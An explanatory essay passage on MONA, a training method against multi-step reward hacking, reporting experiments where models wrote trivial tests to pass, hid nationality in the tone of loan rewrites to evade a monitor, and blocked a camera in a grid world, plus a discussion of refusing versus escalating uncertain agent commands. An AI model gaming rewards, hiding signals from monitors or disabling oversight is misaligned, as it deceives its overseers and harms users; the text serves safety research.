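They target reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behavior its designers don't want. They are especially concerned about hacks that take several steps. For example, the server's agent might first switch off the monitor that records lost files, then delete the backups to free space. If its reward is the space it frees minus a penalty for recorded losses, deleting the backups now earns a high reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the earlier step credit for that later reward, so the agent learns to switch off the monitor.

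MONA removes this credit. After each step, an overseer estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it actually leads to. Training then reinforces the step according to its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval. With r₁, r₂ and r₃ as the rewards at successive steps, and γ as a discount on later rewards, training the first step means maximizing

ordinary reinforcement learning: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

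MONA: r₁ + approval₁

The agent can still learn long plans, as long as each step looks worthwhile to the overseer. The overseer doesn't have to recognize a hack to discourage it. If switching off the monitor looks pointless to the overseer, it gets less approval than an ordinary step, so the agent has no incentive to learn it.

In MONA, the overseer's foresight serves as the surrogate. The method stops training from rewarding the agent for results the overseer didn't foresee, but it doesn't make the overseer's forecasts more accurate.

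Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model was rewarded for making the tests correct, but not for making them thorough. With ordinary training, it learned to write very easy tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests.

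In the second environment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the made-up data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and used the difference in tone to make its decision. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could have without using nationality, and changing the nationality in an application didn't affect its performance.

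The last was a simple grid world called Camera Dropbox. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, where a camera detects it and ends the game. The agent can earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates for a neural-network agent, using the original team's published data. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes in 91.5% of games. With MONA, it never did this and completed the task as intended in 99.9% of games.

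MONA depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model decide on each rewritten application and used the result as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the fixed copy responded to it. A more accurate forecast of rewards can therefore make MONA less safe if it predicts that a step will lead to reward without showing how.

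In episode 43 of Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast (2025), Filan and David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, discussed when an overseer would reward a hack. The danger is an overseer who can foresee that the hack will lead to high reward but not the bad way it will do so. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high reward won't reward the hack, and neither will one who understands the whole hack. Lindner thinks a person imagining what will happen is unlikely to foresee only the reward, but agrees that a prediction market could.

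### What MONA gives up

One objection to MONA is that an overseer weaker than the agent can reward only ideas it understands. Farquhar and colleagues accept much of this, and give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled top players at first, but they later recognized it as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because the human overseers wouldn't have foreseen the move's value.

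They reply that judging an idea is easier than having it, so the agent can still surpass its overseer. They prove a simple version of this. Suppose the approval for each action equals the future reward an expert would earn by taking over afterward. An agent that maximizes immediate reward plus approval then earns at least as much as the expert, because at every step it could do what the expert would do, and it departs from that only when another action scores higher.

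Filan thought that even Move 37 might be less of a problem than it seems, because the professionals who saw it took it seriously. Some of Go programs' new openings are harder cases, since people understood them only after seeing about ten more moves. He suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. This would be a good test of how much MONA reduces performance, because Go programs trained without such a restriction are available for comparison.

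Lindner also gave the example of research proposals, where he often recognizes an excellent idea that he wouldn't have had himself. An experienced researcher may be able to do this, but it's less safe to assume that a model can, given how poorly models judged safety proposals in the test by Baig and colleagues. An overseer with such poor judgment would fail to reward many good ideas and would reward some bad ones that sound good. Training the overseer on real outcomes might improve its judgment, but could also teach it to approve whatever earns a high reward, which would bring back the original incentive.

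Heath tested an imperfect overseer by replacing Camera Dropbox's exact approval with simple models trained on examples of good and bad behavior. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence about how much MONA reduces performance, because the run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. The absence of hacking is also weak evidence, since an agent that has learned to do very little may not have learned to hack either.

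MONA also does nothing about harm that takes a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that listed the expected answer to each test, and Farquhar and colleagues had to discourage this with a penalty on long code. Lindner recommends making each step as large as possible without letting the agent do catastrophic harm within it. Deleting the only copy of the backups takes one command, so on the server even the smallest practical step may be too large. MONA doesn't guarantee that an agent won't hack over several steps either, since each step could happen to look good to the overseer.

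In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. That advice may already be out of date. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) finds that more capable models hack rewards in more sophisticated ways, up to coordinated cyberattacks. The evidence is mixed on whether they also do so more often.

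### Refusing, escalating or going ahead

The table compares these options for the 50 uncertain commands, 49 useful and one harmful, assuming that an expensive check takes ten minutes.

| Response | Useful work given up | Main remaining risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse all 50 | 49 commands | Harm from doing nothing |
| Send all 50 to an engineer | None if the engineer judges correctly, but over eight hours of checking | The engineer approves the harmful command |
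| Try each on a small scale first | Commands with no small version, plus delays | The trial itself does permanent damage |
| Check a random tenth | Almost none, with 50 minutes of checking | A 90% chance that the harmful command runs |
| Train the agent with MONA | Ideas whose value the overseer can't foresee | Harm done in one step |

The loss from using MONA is the hardest to measure, because an agent trained with it may never propose the ideas it would otherwise have had. A company that refuses 49 useful commands can still read the list and reconsider.

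One option is to escalate the action to a person, but people approve too many requests when most are routine, as Anthropic's paid testers did. Escalation works better when requests are few and the person has time to investigate each one.

Refusing and escalating work only if the surrogate is uncertain when it should be. Neither applies to the 950 commands for which the surrogate gave a confident forecast, and the command to delete the cache folder could easily be one of them. A random audit that includes confident forecasts can show how often those forecasts are wrong.

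Filan and Lindner also compared MONA with cautious agents that hand over to a human when they expect a bad result. Filan guessed that MONA would usually accomplish more than these agents, and that a quantilizer might accomplish even more. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the best 10% of the actions a trusted policy might take, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely as under that policy. Lindner did not think either MONA or quantilizers were clearly better, because a developer can adjust either one to trade performance for safety, and he wanted experiments to settle the question.

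Refusing can also be the more dangerous choice. Suppose that leaving a full disk alone has a 0.5% chance of losing customer orders, and an audit of 300 similar repairs found no failures. A company that compares 0.5% with the audit's 1% upper limit will refuse the repair. But if every failure rate seemed equally likely before the audit, the expected rate is now about 0.33%, which makes the repair the safer option. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn about using the upper limit this way in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, and recommend using everything already known about the risk instead of being deliberately conservative.

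A narrower rule would refuse uncertain commands only when their effects are irreversible. This would preserve much more useful work, and the company could handle reversible commands with small trials and audits. But irreversible commands are hard to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues point out that there are usually many ways to bring about the same outcome, which makes a safe set of actions hard to define. For example, a rule against deleting files wouldn't stop an agent from overwriting the only backup with an empty file.
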